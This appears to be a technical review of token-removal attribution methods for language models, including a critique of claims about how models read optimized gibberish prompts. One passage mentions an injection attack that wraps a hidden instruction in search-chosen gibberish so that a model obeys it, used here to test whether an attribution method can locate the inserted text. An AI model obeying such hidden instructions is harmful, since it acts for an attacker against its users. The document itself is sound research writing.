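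Another correction needs less compute and leaves the model unchanged. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) replaced words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured how far the overall mix of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers shifted. Fitting a simple linear adjustment to the model's outputs reduced the shift. The adjustment suits questions with a few fixed answers, since a full version for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need ten billion numbers. They also observed that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed, which is more useful for a removal test. Removing one token out of fifty should therefore cause much less bias than removing forty.

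The choice of method can still matter a lot for newer models when most of the text is removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models, once deleting the unselected tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other examples. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the selected tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time for Llama-3.2 with deletion, but only 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Changing the method moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. These tests removed 80% of the tokens, so they are better evidence about removing many tokens than about removing one.

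### Letting the model choose the substitutes

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also uses averaging, but without BERT. It keeps the absent token's position in the prompt and treats the token's identity as unknown, so any token in the vocabulary could fill that position. The score is the log-probability of the response given the full prompt, minus the log of the response's average probability over all these possible tokens.

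The model under test supplies the weights for the average. A left-to-right model predicts a token only from the text before it, but the text after the gap also contains evidence about what was there. Bayes' rule combines the two. The weight of substitute v is proportional to

P(v | earlier tokens) × P(later prompt tokens | earlier tokens, v)

A substitute gets a large weight if it is likely after the beginning of the prompt and also makes the rest of the prompt likely. This avoids relying on a second model with different token probabilities. But it takes a lot of computation, because every position needs a run for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt takes two million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable substitutes, but they leave that for later work.

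Shilpika and colleagues also calculate the entropy of the weights, which is zero when only one token could fill the gap and highest when all tokens are equally likely. When a token's score is near zero, low entropy means that the rest of the prompt already implies the token, so hiding it removes little information. High entropy means that almost any token could go there and the response would be about as likely, and they call such a token a "noise token". They expect noise tokens to be rare when a well-trained model reads a sensible prompt, and they found more of them in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The study used only seven prompts and eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

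### When the prompt is already strange

All these experiments started from readable text, which a gap can make odd, but the GoldMine string was already odd. If the model reacted only to gaps, deleting any token from the string should have roughly the same effect. Large differences between tokens therefore need another explanation, though it may still be a side effect of the deletion, such as two fragments joining to form a new word.

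The concern that Hase and colleagues raise is harder to dismiss, because the full string is as far from the training data as the shortened one, and the model's reaction to either could be an accident of its training. However, models that played no part in the search could also read the strings, so the ability isn't peculiar to one set of weights. Different models might still rely on different tokens, and running the removal test on several models would show whether they do.

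Averaging over likely substitutes has a more basic problem with gibberish, because it isn't clear what a likely substitute for "baaelkrie" would be. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of substitutes affects the scores even in ordinary film reviews. Treating all tokens as equally likely gave poor explanations, and adapting BERT to film reviews lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007. For gibberish, there is no large collection of typical text to adapt BERT to, apart from more strings produced by the same search.

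The method of Shilpika and colleagues gives an answer for any string, because the model can always assign probabilities. But the weights then favour tokens that make the string slightly more regular, perhaps by completing a fragment, and there is no reason to think this is a neutral way to represent a token's absence. The earlier problem with predictable tokens mostly disappears, because gibberish contains few of them, and a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can score up to 9.2 nats. "Noise tokens" should also be common in such strings, however good the model is.

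The search that produced the string kept the replacements that made the original sentence more likely, so replacing even an unimportant token will tend to lower that sentence's probability a little. A replacement score should therefore be compared with the typical score in the same string, not with zero. Deletion may be less affected, since the search never tried a shorter string.

Deletion and averaging can also disagree when a token is a filler, meaning that deleting it changes the output but many unrelated tokens could replace it. A filler scores high under deletion and low under averaging, and both scores are correct. Substitution experiments on machine-generated prompts, discussed later, depend on this difference.

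### How often two methods agree

Jiang and colleagues tested whether deletion and zeroing lead to the same choice of word. Their system ranks the words of a question by their influence on the model's response, then picks the most influential word among those the model labels irrelevant when prompted. They ran it twice on primary-school math problems, measuring influence once by deletion and once by zeroing the stored keys and values. Both runs picked the same word on 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

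This agreement suggests that position shifts did not produce most of the high scores under deletion. Zeroing keeps every token in place, so if shifts had produced them, the two methods should have disagreed more often. The Qwen figure is stronger evidence because the system picked a word on 92.1% of questions for Qwen but only 15.9% for Gemma. If questions without a pick count as agreement, they could account for most of the Gemma figure.

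The check compares only one word per question, not the whole ranking, and the system had already skipped the words the model identified as relevant, such as the numbers in a problem. The questions were also readable. In an unnatural string, later positions may have to combine several fragments to recover a word, so more copied information could survive zeroing. The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to such strings until someone repeats the comparison on them.

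### Token, word or sentence

The tester also has to decide how much to remove at a time. Removing single tokens gives the most detail, but tokens often don't match units of meaning. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", so removing "sp" leaves a different word. Removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast" leaves the name of a city that doesn't exist. The problem is worse with numbers. If a tokenizer splits "20" into two digits, deleting the second turns a 20% rise into a 2% rise, so the test measures the effect of a false figure instead of a missing one.

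Splitting a word can also make its scores too low. If a word consists of three fragments, the model may be able to guess it from any two, so each fragment seems unimportant even when the response depends on the word. Shilpika and colleagues saw a similar pattern in prompt labels. "Question", a single token, scored high, while "Passage", which was split into two tokens, scored lower. Basu and Chakraborty also say that splitting can dilute scores, but they don't describe it as decisive. GPT-2's tokenizer breaks Hindi into about eight times as many tokens as English, yet explanations of the model's Hindi predictions did fairly well on their test.

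Researchers usually remove all fragments of a word together. Jiang and colleagues group tokens into words, using spaces and punctuation marks as boundaries. Miglani and colleagues also recommend scoring features that depend on each other, such as a city and its state, as one group. Testing every token in a long document would take too many runs, so removing whole sentences is more practical, but a sentence's score doesn't show which word in it mattered.

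An unreadable prompt has no sentences and few clear words. Spaces and punctuation are a reasonable first guide to which tokens belong together, but they would split "Gold" from "Mine" in `Gold-Mine` and treat `priceungeureau` as one unit, although only its beginning resembles a word from the original sentence. It makes sense to score single tokens first, then repeat the test with fragments grouped into any recognisable word, name or number. If a group scores much higher than its parts, the single-token scores missed some of the model's reliance on it.

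### A routine for testing a noisy prompt

1. Run the unchanged prompt several times. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can vary slightly between runs on graphics processors, even when the text is identical. Ignore removal scores smaller than this variation.
2. Choose the units, keeping the parts of each number and each recognisable word together.
3. Delete each unit in turn from the list of tokens and record the score.
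4. Repeat the test with a method that has different side effects. With an open model, block attention to the unit from the first layer while the model reads the prompt. With text access only, replace the unit with several random ones from other noisy prompts and average the scores.
5. Rely on the units that rank high both times. If a unit ranks high only under deletion, look at what the deletion did to its neighbours, and check whether an unrelated token in the same place restores the output.

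## Removing more than one token: repetition, dependence and cost

The routine above removes one unit at a time and leaves the others in place. This gives misleading results when two tokens carry the same information or when neither is useful without the other.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after the full prompt and 0.1 when tokens A and B are both deleted. If A and B repeat the same fact, deleting only one leaves the probability at 0.9. If they are two halves of one fact, deleting either half lowers it to 0.1, just as deleting both does.

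| Invented example | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with only one of them | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Removal score of each token | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 1.6 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Removing two tokens one at a time misses their effect entirely if either is enough on its own, and counts it twice if both are needed. A tester can detect either problem by removing both together and comparing the result with the sum of the two single-removal scores.

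*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls items redundant when their combined influence is less than the sum of their separate influences, and synergistic when it is more. This definition measures influence by adding tokens to an empty prompt. If either of two tokens is enough, adding one alone raises the probability by 0.8, and adding both also raises it by 0.8 rather than 1.6.

Whether two tokens seem to interact also depends on the scale. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither token, 0.3 with either one and 0.9 with both. Removing either token lowers the probability by 0.6, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. This is less than the sum of the separate effects, 1.2, so each token's effect seems to depend on the other token. In log-probabilities, removing either token causes a drop of 1.1 nats and removing both causes a drop of 2.2, so the effects add up. Anyone who reports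 an interaction should say which scale they used.

*SPEX* by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reports a classifier that rated the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Hiding "never" turned the rating negative. Methods that score words separately scored both "never" and "fails" as positive, although "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it.

### Shapley values share the credit but hide the difference

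A popular alternative to single removals is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. To apply it to a prompt, imagine starting with no tokens and adding them one at a time in a random order, each in its proper place in the text. The Shapley value of a token is the average rise in the probability of the answer when that token arrives, taken over all possible orders:

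φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the probability of the answer when only the tokens in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the tokens in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two tokens can be added in two orders. If either token is enough, adding the first raises the probability by 0.8 and adding the second changes nothing. If both are needed, adding the first changes nothing and adding the second raises the probability by 0.8. Each token comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases.

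Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, here 0.8, while neither pair of removal scores does. But Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.4 don't show whether deleting A alone would be harmless or very damaging. Single removals show this, and deleting the pair shows the joint effect that single removals miss, so the three removal results are more informative than the two Shapley values.

### A prediction for the GoldMine string

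The GoldMine string has traces of the company's name in two places, `#GM;;heidisation Inc.` and `Gold-Mine`. Nothing in the search that produced the string favored removing a redundant trace.

Suppose the tester asks a model which company the text is about. Deleting "GM" should have little effect, because "Gold-Mine" gives the name almost in full. Deleting "Gold-Mine" should have a larger effect, because "GM" could stand for many names, including General Motors. Deleting both should have a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. The opposite may happen within "Gold-Mine". If "Gold" and "Mine" are of little use apart, the effects of deleting each one will add up to more than the effect of deleting both.

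This prediction is untested, but checking it takes only a few extra runs. If it is right, a low score for "GM" doesn't show that the model ignores those letters.

### How quickly the number of runs grows

In the GoldMine string, a person can guess which tokens overlap. Without such a guess, the tester has to search through combinations of tokens, and the computation needed depends on how many they try.

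| Procedure for a 40-token prompt | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Full prompt and each single removal | 41 |
| The same, plus every pair | 821 |
| Greedy pruning until nothing is left | 820 |
| Every subset of the tokens | about 1.1 trillion |

At a thousand runs per second, testing every subset would take about 35 years. Computing exact Shapley values requires all of these runs, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample. Testing every pair is feasible for a short prompt, but it misses a fact that appears three times, because deleting any two copies leaves the third.

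### Greedy pruning

Greedy pruning costs about as much as testing every pair, and it can follow overlaps among any number of tokens. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, set it out as follows:

1. Choose an objective to preserve, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Delete each remaining token in turn, record the objective without it, and put the token back.
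3. Permanently delete the token whose absence left the objective highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened text until it reaches the target length.

The order in which tokens are permanently deleted gives their ranking. With 40 tokens, the first round takes 40 runs, the second takes 39, and so on down to 1, for a total of 820 runs.

Rescoring after each deletion reveals repetition. If either A or B is enough, both score zero at first, so the procedure can delete A with no effect. In the next round, B is the only remaining copy and scores 0.8. A and B end up far apart in the ranking, although they are interchangeable and only a tie-break decided which was deleted first. An early deletion therefore doesn't prove that a token was useless in the full prompt. If both tokens are needed, the procedure keeps both until late, and once it deletes one, deleting the other has no further effect.

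Singh and Hakkani-Tür applied the procedure to the reasoning that a model writes between a question and its answer. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R_K the reasoning tokens still in place. They compared two objectives:

- answer-only: log P(A | Q, R_K)
- joint: log P(R_K, A | Q) = log P(R_K | Q) + log P(A | Q, R_K)

The joint objective also rewards reasoning to which the model assigns high probability, regardless of the answer. The answer-only objective is better for unnatural strings, because deleting a very unlikely token improves the first term of the joint objective even if the model relied on that token. Researchers have also pruned machine-generated prompts, with the required continuation in place of the answer.

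#### Do the surviving tokens matter?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested whether pruning had kept the useful tokens by training two weaker models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on the shortened reasoning and measuring their accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the original solutions to problems from three test sets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). Singh and Hakkani-Tür kept only the solutions with correct answers and pruned them, usually with the joint objective and the same model that had written them.

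They compared greedy pruning with four other ways to shorten the same solutions to the same length. One deleted tokens at random, another the most predictable tokens, and a third the tokens that received the least attention from later tokens. The fourth used a classifier trained on importance labels from GPT-4. The weaker models learned best from the greedily pruned solutions, and they also learned to write shorter solutions themselves. After training on solutions cut to 70% of their length, a student averaged 134 tokens per arithmetic solution, compared with 189 after training on the full ones.

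This is good evidence that greedy pruning keeps text that is useful to learn from, but weaker evidence about which tokens the original model used to reach its answer, since text can help teach a student for other reasons. The pruned solutions stayed mostly readable at 70% of their original length, but heavier pruning of an input can leave text that looks like nonsense, a problem discussed in a later section.

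#### Which tokens survive longest?

GPT-5-mini sorted the tokens of 1,000 arithmetic solutions into six groups by their role. Symbolic mathematics, such as digits and equations, was kept longest. Pronouns and other references to things already mentioned were removed early, and arithmetic in words, such as "half" and "twice", was also removed faster than under random deletion. Names, grammatical words and phrases like "first, we need to" were removed at closer to the random rate.

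The differences between the groups shrank under the answer-only objective, although symbols still lasted longest and references were still removed early. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the joint objective, which favors keeping predictable tokens. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür deleted the most predictable tokens first, symbolic mathematics was removed early, so the symbols must often have been easy to predict.

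The ranking also depended on which model did the pruning. When the weaker Llama-2-7B pruned Qwen's solutions, symbols still lasted longest, but names lasted longer than under random deletion instead of being removed sooner. Student models trained on these solutions were also less accurate.

Scores from the first round predicted the effects of later deletions less accurately than scores recalculated as tokens were removed. This is a problem for anyone who shortens a prompt by running the ordinary removal test once and deleting all the low-scoring tokens together, since some of those tokens may have scored low only because others were still there to replace them.

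Singh and Hakkani-Tür say only that the ranks show how sensitive the likelihood is to deleting tokens. They do not treat the ranks as faithful or causal explanations of the model's internal computation, or as reasoning steps that people can interpret. They also acknowledge that the procedure looks only one step ahead and may miss the best subset of a given size.

The procedure takes a lot of computation on longer texts. Reducing a 250-token solution to 70% of its length takes about 16,000 runs, and pruning 8,000 solutions of about this length took 20 hours on eight H100 processors. Doubling the length quadruples the number of runs, and each run takes more computation. A faster version may be possible, because a small network trained on 200 examples could predict the scores from the model's attention patterns, with a correlation of 0.88 on new examples.

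### Learning from random removals

Another way to save runs is to delete many pieces at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with the sentences in a document. Each run keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability and records the probability p of the original response. The method converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model that predicts this number from the sentences present. Each sentence's weight is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which suits responses that depend on only a few sentences.

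In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where single removals would have taken 99. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three test sets by deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring the fall in the response's log-probability. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single removals. Single removals are by definition the best way to find the one sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability most, so the results for three and five sentences are more informative.

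Random removals sometimes delete both copies of a repeated fact, so this method can give credit to tokens that score zero in single removals. But the linear model can't show that they are copies. In the invented example, a linear fit to the four probabilities gives each token a weight of 0.4, as Shapley values do, whether either token is enough or both are needed. The fit also misses all four probabilities by 0.2, a sign that the linear model is a poor fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear models to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest setting aside a few runs to check the model's predictions.

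They also found that the scores predicted the effects of random removals less well for words than for sentences. They suggest this may be because a response depends on many separate words, or because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fitting method to single tokens, again on the grounds that a model often relies on a small subset of them.

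One test in *ContextCite* used an attack that surrounds a hidden instruction with gibberish, chosen by a search to make a model more likely to obey. The method ranked the inserted text as the most influential source in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. It can therefore find an unreadable passage within a readable document, but these scores don't show which tokens in the passage made the attack work.

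A prompt made entirely of gibberish is harder to test this way. Removing half the tokens from an unnatural string may leave the model unable to translate it, and most runs would then fail. Removing a smaller share would help, but both copies of a fact would then disappear together less often. A given pair of tokens is missing from 25% of runs when half the tokens are removed, and from 4% when a fifth are removed.

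### Searching for interactions

*SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* also use random removals, but they estimate effects for groups of tokens as well as for single ones. They write the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|T∩S| F(T)

Here S is the set of tokens left in the prompt, and F(T) is the size of the term for group T. In the invented example, the terms for A and B alone are both −0.2, whether either token is enough or both are needed. The term for the pair distinguishes these two cases, which Shapley values do not. It is −0.2 if either token is enough and +0.2 if both are needed.

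A 40-token prompt has about a trillion such terms, so both methods assume that only a few are large. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues choose the removals with an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages from noisy signals, and decode the large terms from the model's outputs. *SPEX* handled about 1,000 inputs, compared with around 20 for earlier interaction methods. It predicted the outputs for new random removals up to 20% more accurately than methods that score inputs separately, but it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs.

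Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a group of tokens has a large term, the same group with one token left out usually has one too (more than 80% of the time in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images). Decision trees are good at finding patterns that build up this way, so *ProxySPEX* fits a collection of them to the outputs and reads the large terms off the trees. Across four test sets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model.

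For n inputs, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs. For 40 tokens, that is about 430 to 1,700 runs, so testing every pair is a reasonable alternative at 780 runs. For 500 tokens, it is about 9,000 to 36,000 runs, while testing every pair would take nearly 125,000. Neither paper tested unreadable prompts, and both remove a token by replacing it with a mask, so the earlier doubts about placeholders apply to models that write from left to right.

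### Making single removals cheaper

Other researchers keep the single-removal score but try to compute it faster. *AttriBoT* combines three shortcuts for long documents. The first reuses the stored keys and values for all text before the deleted part. This should halve the computation, but in practice it made the test about 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the scores.

The second shortcut deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The sentences therefore seem to have interacted little in this test, although it could also be that most paragraphs had at most one sentence that mattered. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the scores of fragments in a gibberish string to add up in the same way.

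The third shortcut scores the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models correlated with those from the 70-billion-parameter model at 0.88 and 0.94, respectively. Together, the shortcuts made the test more than 300 times faster in some settings. Before using a smaller model on an unnatural string, a tester should check that the model can interpret it.

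#### Estimating every score at once

None of these shortcuts guarantees accurate scores. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (November 2026) proved a guarantee for an algorithm that estimates all the single-removal scores together. They assign each token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and raising it reduces how much other positions can attend to that token. The model's output changes smoothly with these numbers, so it has a Taylor expansion around the full prompt, which is a sum of first-order terms for the slopes, second-order terms for the curvature, and so on.

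A single backward pass gives the slopes for all tokens. To estimate the higher-order terms, the algorithm turns all the dials together in random directions and tracks how the slopes change. Each such "sketch" contains some information about every token. The algorithm also estimates which tokens have the largest errors in their estimates, and tests those tokens by removing them.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which says that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the coefficients of order r, its overall size must satisfy

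‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Under this assumption, the algorithm estimates every score to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of

min{n, √log(1/ε) / ε}

evaluations of the model. It never needs more than n, and for long prompts the number depends only on the accuracy required.

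Liaw and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can't improve on this by more than a constant factor if it learns about the model only through queries that return the output, its slopes and how the slopes change in a chosen direction. An algorithm that examines the model's computation in other ways might need fewer queries.

The constant factors are large, however. With the settings used in the proof, reaching an error of 1/64 of the stability bound α(4) with 99% confidence would take about 74,000 evaluations, so a saving is guaranteed only for prompts longer than about 74,000 tokens. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run. Proofs often use cautious settings, though, and far fewer sketches may be enough in practice.

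In the much smaller experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns, which only the seventh passage mentioned. They removed whole passages, not tokens, testing the seventh directly and using eight sketches at a time for the other eleven. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an older kind of sketch. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a minimal proof of concept and note that testing all twelve passages directly might have been faster. The experiment doesn't show whether stability holds for single tokens, or for gibberish, where changing one fragment might alter how the model processes the rest.

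Faster single removals still miss repeated facts, because the correct score for either copy is close to zero. For an unreadable prompt of a few dozen tokens, the 41 or so single removals already take little compute, and extra runs are better used to delete pairs and groups of tokens.

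## Testing the claim that models extract keywords from unreadable strings

Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time from the unnatural versions of 100 simple arithmetic problems, including the one about Carly's starfish. They wanted to know whether a model depends more on the words left over from the original problem than on the text the search added.

### The removal experiment

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had not been used in the search, and scored each token by how far deleting it moved the final hidden state. They then split the tokens into original tokens, which also occur in the original problem, and added tokens, which don't. In Carly's string, "7", "seastar" and "with" are original, and "algebra", "dinner" and "WriteStatus" are added.

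Duan and colleagues plotted the two groups' scores in two ways. In the first plot, original tokens are more concentrated than added tokens above a score of 0.2, and most added tokens lie in the lower range. The second plot uses each token's rank within its own string, from 0 to 1, and shows most original tokens ranking high and most added tokens ranking low. Duan and colleagues concluded that models extract keywords and filter out the noise.

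The plots are good evidence that the two groups differ, but the distributions overlap, since some added tokens score high and some original tokens score low. Duan and colleagues don't report how large the overlap is.

The overlap could matter a lot, because the plots compare densities, not numbers of tokens. Suppose a string has 15 original tokens and 40 added ones, and that 60% of the original tokens but only 25% of the added ones score above 0.2. Someone who didn't know the original problem and picked the tokens scoring above 0.2 would get 9 original tokens and 10 added ones, even though the two groups' scores clearly differ.

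The experiment supports the claim that deleting an original token usually moves the hidden state further than deleting an added one. It doesn't support the stronger claim in NUS Computing's summary that the gibberish is "effectively ignored", or the description of the models as "filtering out noise" in Duan and colleagues' summary for non-specialists. If a model ignored a token, deleting that token would leave the output almost unchanged. A low rank can't show this, because some token has to rank last in every string, however much deleting it changes the hidden state.

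### Added tokens can carry meaning too

Some of the overlap may come from how the experiment sorts the tokens. For example, the unnatural version of another sentence in the study, "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", contains "EcoGardens", "launched", "initiative", `sust "able`, `nouvelles` and `packstoff`. "Nouvelles" is French for "new", and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. The experiment would count both as added tokens because neither occurs in the English sentence, although they probably help the model recover "new" and "packaging".

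The same string also contains "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse". These words are unrelated to EcoGardens, but they fit the task the search optimised for, which was translating garbled text. They may act as a kind of instruction, though this is a guess. Deleting them and then using the string with both a translation request and an ordinary question would test this.

The group of original tokens is also mixed, since it includes "with" and "and", which few people would call keywords. So the experiment compares tokens the search kept with tokens it brought in, which isn't quite the same as comparing keywords with noise. Each group probably contains some tokens that matter and some that don't.

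### More than a bag of words

The question-answering results are separate evidence about what the models use. The table shows them for each of the five models that had no role in the search. "Shuffled" is the mix of shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search starts from.

| Correct answers (%) | Facts, original | Facts, shuffled | Facts, unnatural | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, unnatural |
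|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

On both tasks, every model did better with the unnatural strings than with the shuffled words, even though the unnatural strings are usually missing a few of the original words. The search must therefore have added or arranged something that the models use.

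It could have improved the order of the words. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions using a written line of reasoning. In one setup, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 69.6% with its words in random order and 84.2% with the intact text. When the shuffling kept groups of three consecutive words together, accuracy was 78.3%, so even short stretches of correct order recovered much of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

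When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead of the reasoning, the models needed much longer stretches of intact text. A problem like Carly's is more like a question than a line of reasoning, because it states facts without working out the answer, so this result is consistent with the low score for shuffled arithmetic.

Shuffling also does less harm when the text already contains the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own reasoning, which usually includes the final number, on competition mathematics problems and made them answer at once. The models scored between 78% and 91% with the reasoning intact and between 62% and 90% with its words in random order. On programming problems, where the model has to write a whole program, the same shuffling reduced one model's score from 56% to 0.3%. The invented facts in the table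 are like the mathematics problems, since a model can copy the answer from the context, and the arithmetic problems are more like the programming problems.

A weakness of the comparison with shuffled text is that the baseline is a single random shuffle, while the unnatural string came from a long search for text that models can translate. Some shuffles must be easier to understand than others, so a search over word orders alone might have closed part of the gap without adding any new tokens.

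The gap also depends on the format. In a second version of the test, Duan and colleagues sent the string in one message and the question in the next. The average gap between unnatural and shuffled text stayed at 26 points for invented facts but shrank from 27 points to 18 for arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B, the model in the removal experiment, the arithmetic gap fell from 32 points to 9, and a 9-point gap on 100 problems could be chance. The same change raised this model's score on the original problems from 58% to 77%, so its arithmetic results aren't very stable.

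### The keyword-only control

Duan and colleagues also tested directly whether keywords are enough. They ranked the tokens in the original problems with a saliency method, a common way of estimating which parts of an input most influence a prediction. They kept the top 30%, 50% or 70% in their original order and dropped the rest. In another version, they mixed random tokens into the shortened text.

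| Share of original tokens kept | Accuracy, shortened text | Accuracy, with random tokens mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 7–10% |
| 50% | 6–14% | 11–16% |
| 70% | 12–25% | 16–28% |

The ranges cover Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-70B. These models scored between 41% and 75% with the unnatural strings. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that the strings preserve a hidden structure that the models rely on for reasoning.

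The printed example suggests a simpler explanation. At 70%, Carly's problem became "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." The ranking kept "each" and "and" but dropped the 14, without which nobody can work out the total number of arms (7 × 5 + 14 = 49). The unnatural version still contains all three numbers.

One example can't show how often this happened, but the scores suggest it was common. Llama-3-70B solved all 100 original problems but only 24% of the shortened versions, even though the shortened text keeps the word order and is still fairly readable. Missing facts explain this drop better than poor comprehension does. If a problem needs three numbers and each has an independent 70% chance of being kept, all three are kept in only 34% of cases. The control therefore shows that this ranking chose its keywords badly, but not whether well-chosen keywords would be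 enough.

Choosing words by part of speech would have avoided this. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) defines several increasingly severe cuts, one of which keeps only nouns, verbs and cardinal numbers. That rule reduces Carly's problem to "Carly collected 7 starfish 5 arms one seastar 14 arms". It keeps 10 of the 14 words, about the same share as in the 70% control, including every number.

Learned methods for choosing tokens can also do much better. *Telegraph English* (2026) reports results for LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting the tokens it rates as least important. With half the tokens gone, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about key facts fell only from 100% to 99%. Accuracy fell more on questions about fine details, by 6.3 points for GPT-4o and 11.8 for GPT-4o-mini. In a short arithmetic problem, every number is a detail the answer depends on, so a good control has to keep the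 numbers.

Mixing random tokens into the shortened text did not lower accuracy. When 70% of the original tokens remained, accuracy averaged 20% without the random tokens and 21% with them. This result supports the claim that models can disregard noise, and it is more direct evidence than the removal plots, although accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

Experiments on readable text are consistent with the keyword claim. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that inserting superfluous text had little effect on accuracy, while typing errors consistently reduced it. Swapped letters lowered the arithmetic accuracy of a model with about 70 billion parameters by 13 points. Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering, 1.6 times the loss without reasoning. Models seem to cope well with extra text but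 less well with damage to the words they need. However, random insertions differ from the added tokens in an unnatural string, which the search chose for their effect on the model.

### Did the search build the keywords in?

The search starts from the original words and is more likely to keep those that help the models translate the string, because replacing them lowers the score. This selection alone would tend to give the original tokens that remain at the end high removal scores.

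This limits how far the finding extends, but it doesn't make the scores wrong, since the model may well depend on the surviving words. The experiment shows that a model relies on the original words in strings made by altering a text that contained them, but it can't show that models read every kind of unreadable text by looking for familiar words.

Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they barred the original words, but they give no figures. The original words may be hard to replace, which would support the keyword claim. The search may also have failed for technical reasons. When the starting text has no connection to the target sentence, swapping one token may hardly raise the probability of a correct translation, so the search has little to guide it. Some strings found this way may still have worked, perhaps with foreign words like "nouvelles". They would be ideal for a removal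 test, because no token in them could score high just because it was left over from the original sentence.

### Position, word type and the missing question

In Duan and colleagues' formula, the model receives only the unnatural string. Carly's string ends with `Zwezeichnung OK`, so the final hidden state is used to predict what follows "OK". That state doesn't need to contain the number of arms, because the model hasn't read the question about it yet. In another part of the study, they found that the model's representation of an unnatural string moved closer to that of the plain text as the model read the question, especially at the words that the question shared with the topic. The removal experiment therefore measured each token's effect before the model had received the question, which by their own account helps it make sense of the string.

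A token's position could also affect its score. When the tester deletes the last token, they measure the state at a different token, which probably produces a large distance whatever the deleted token means. Tokens just before the end may also have an unusually strong effect. The GoldMine, starfish and EcoGardens strings all end in added text, so these effects would raise the scores of added tokens and make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Duan and colleagues don't report scores by position, so it isn't clear whether the other strings follow the same pattern.

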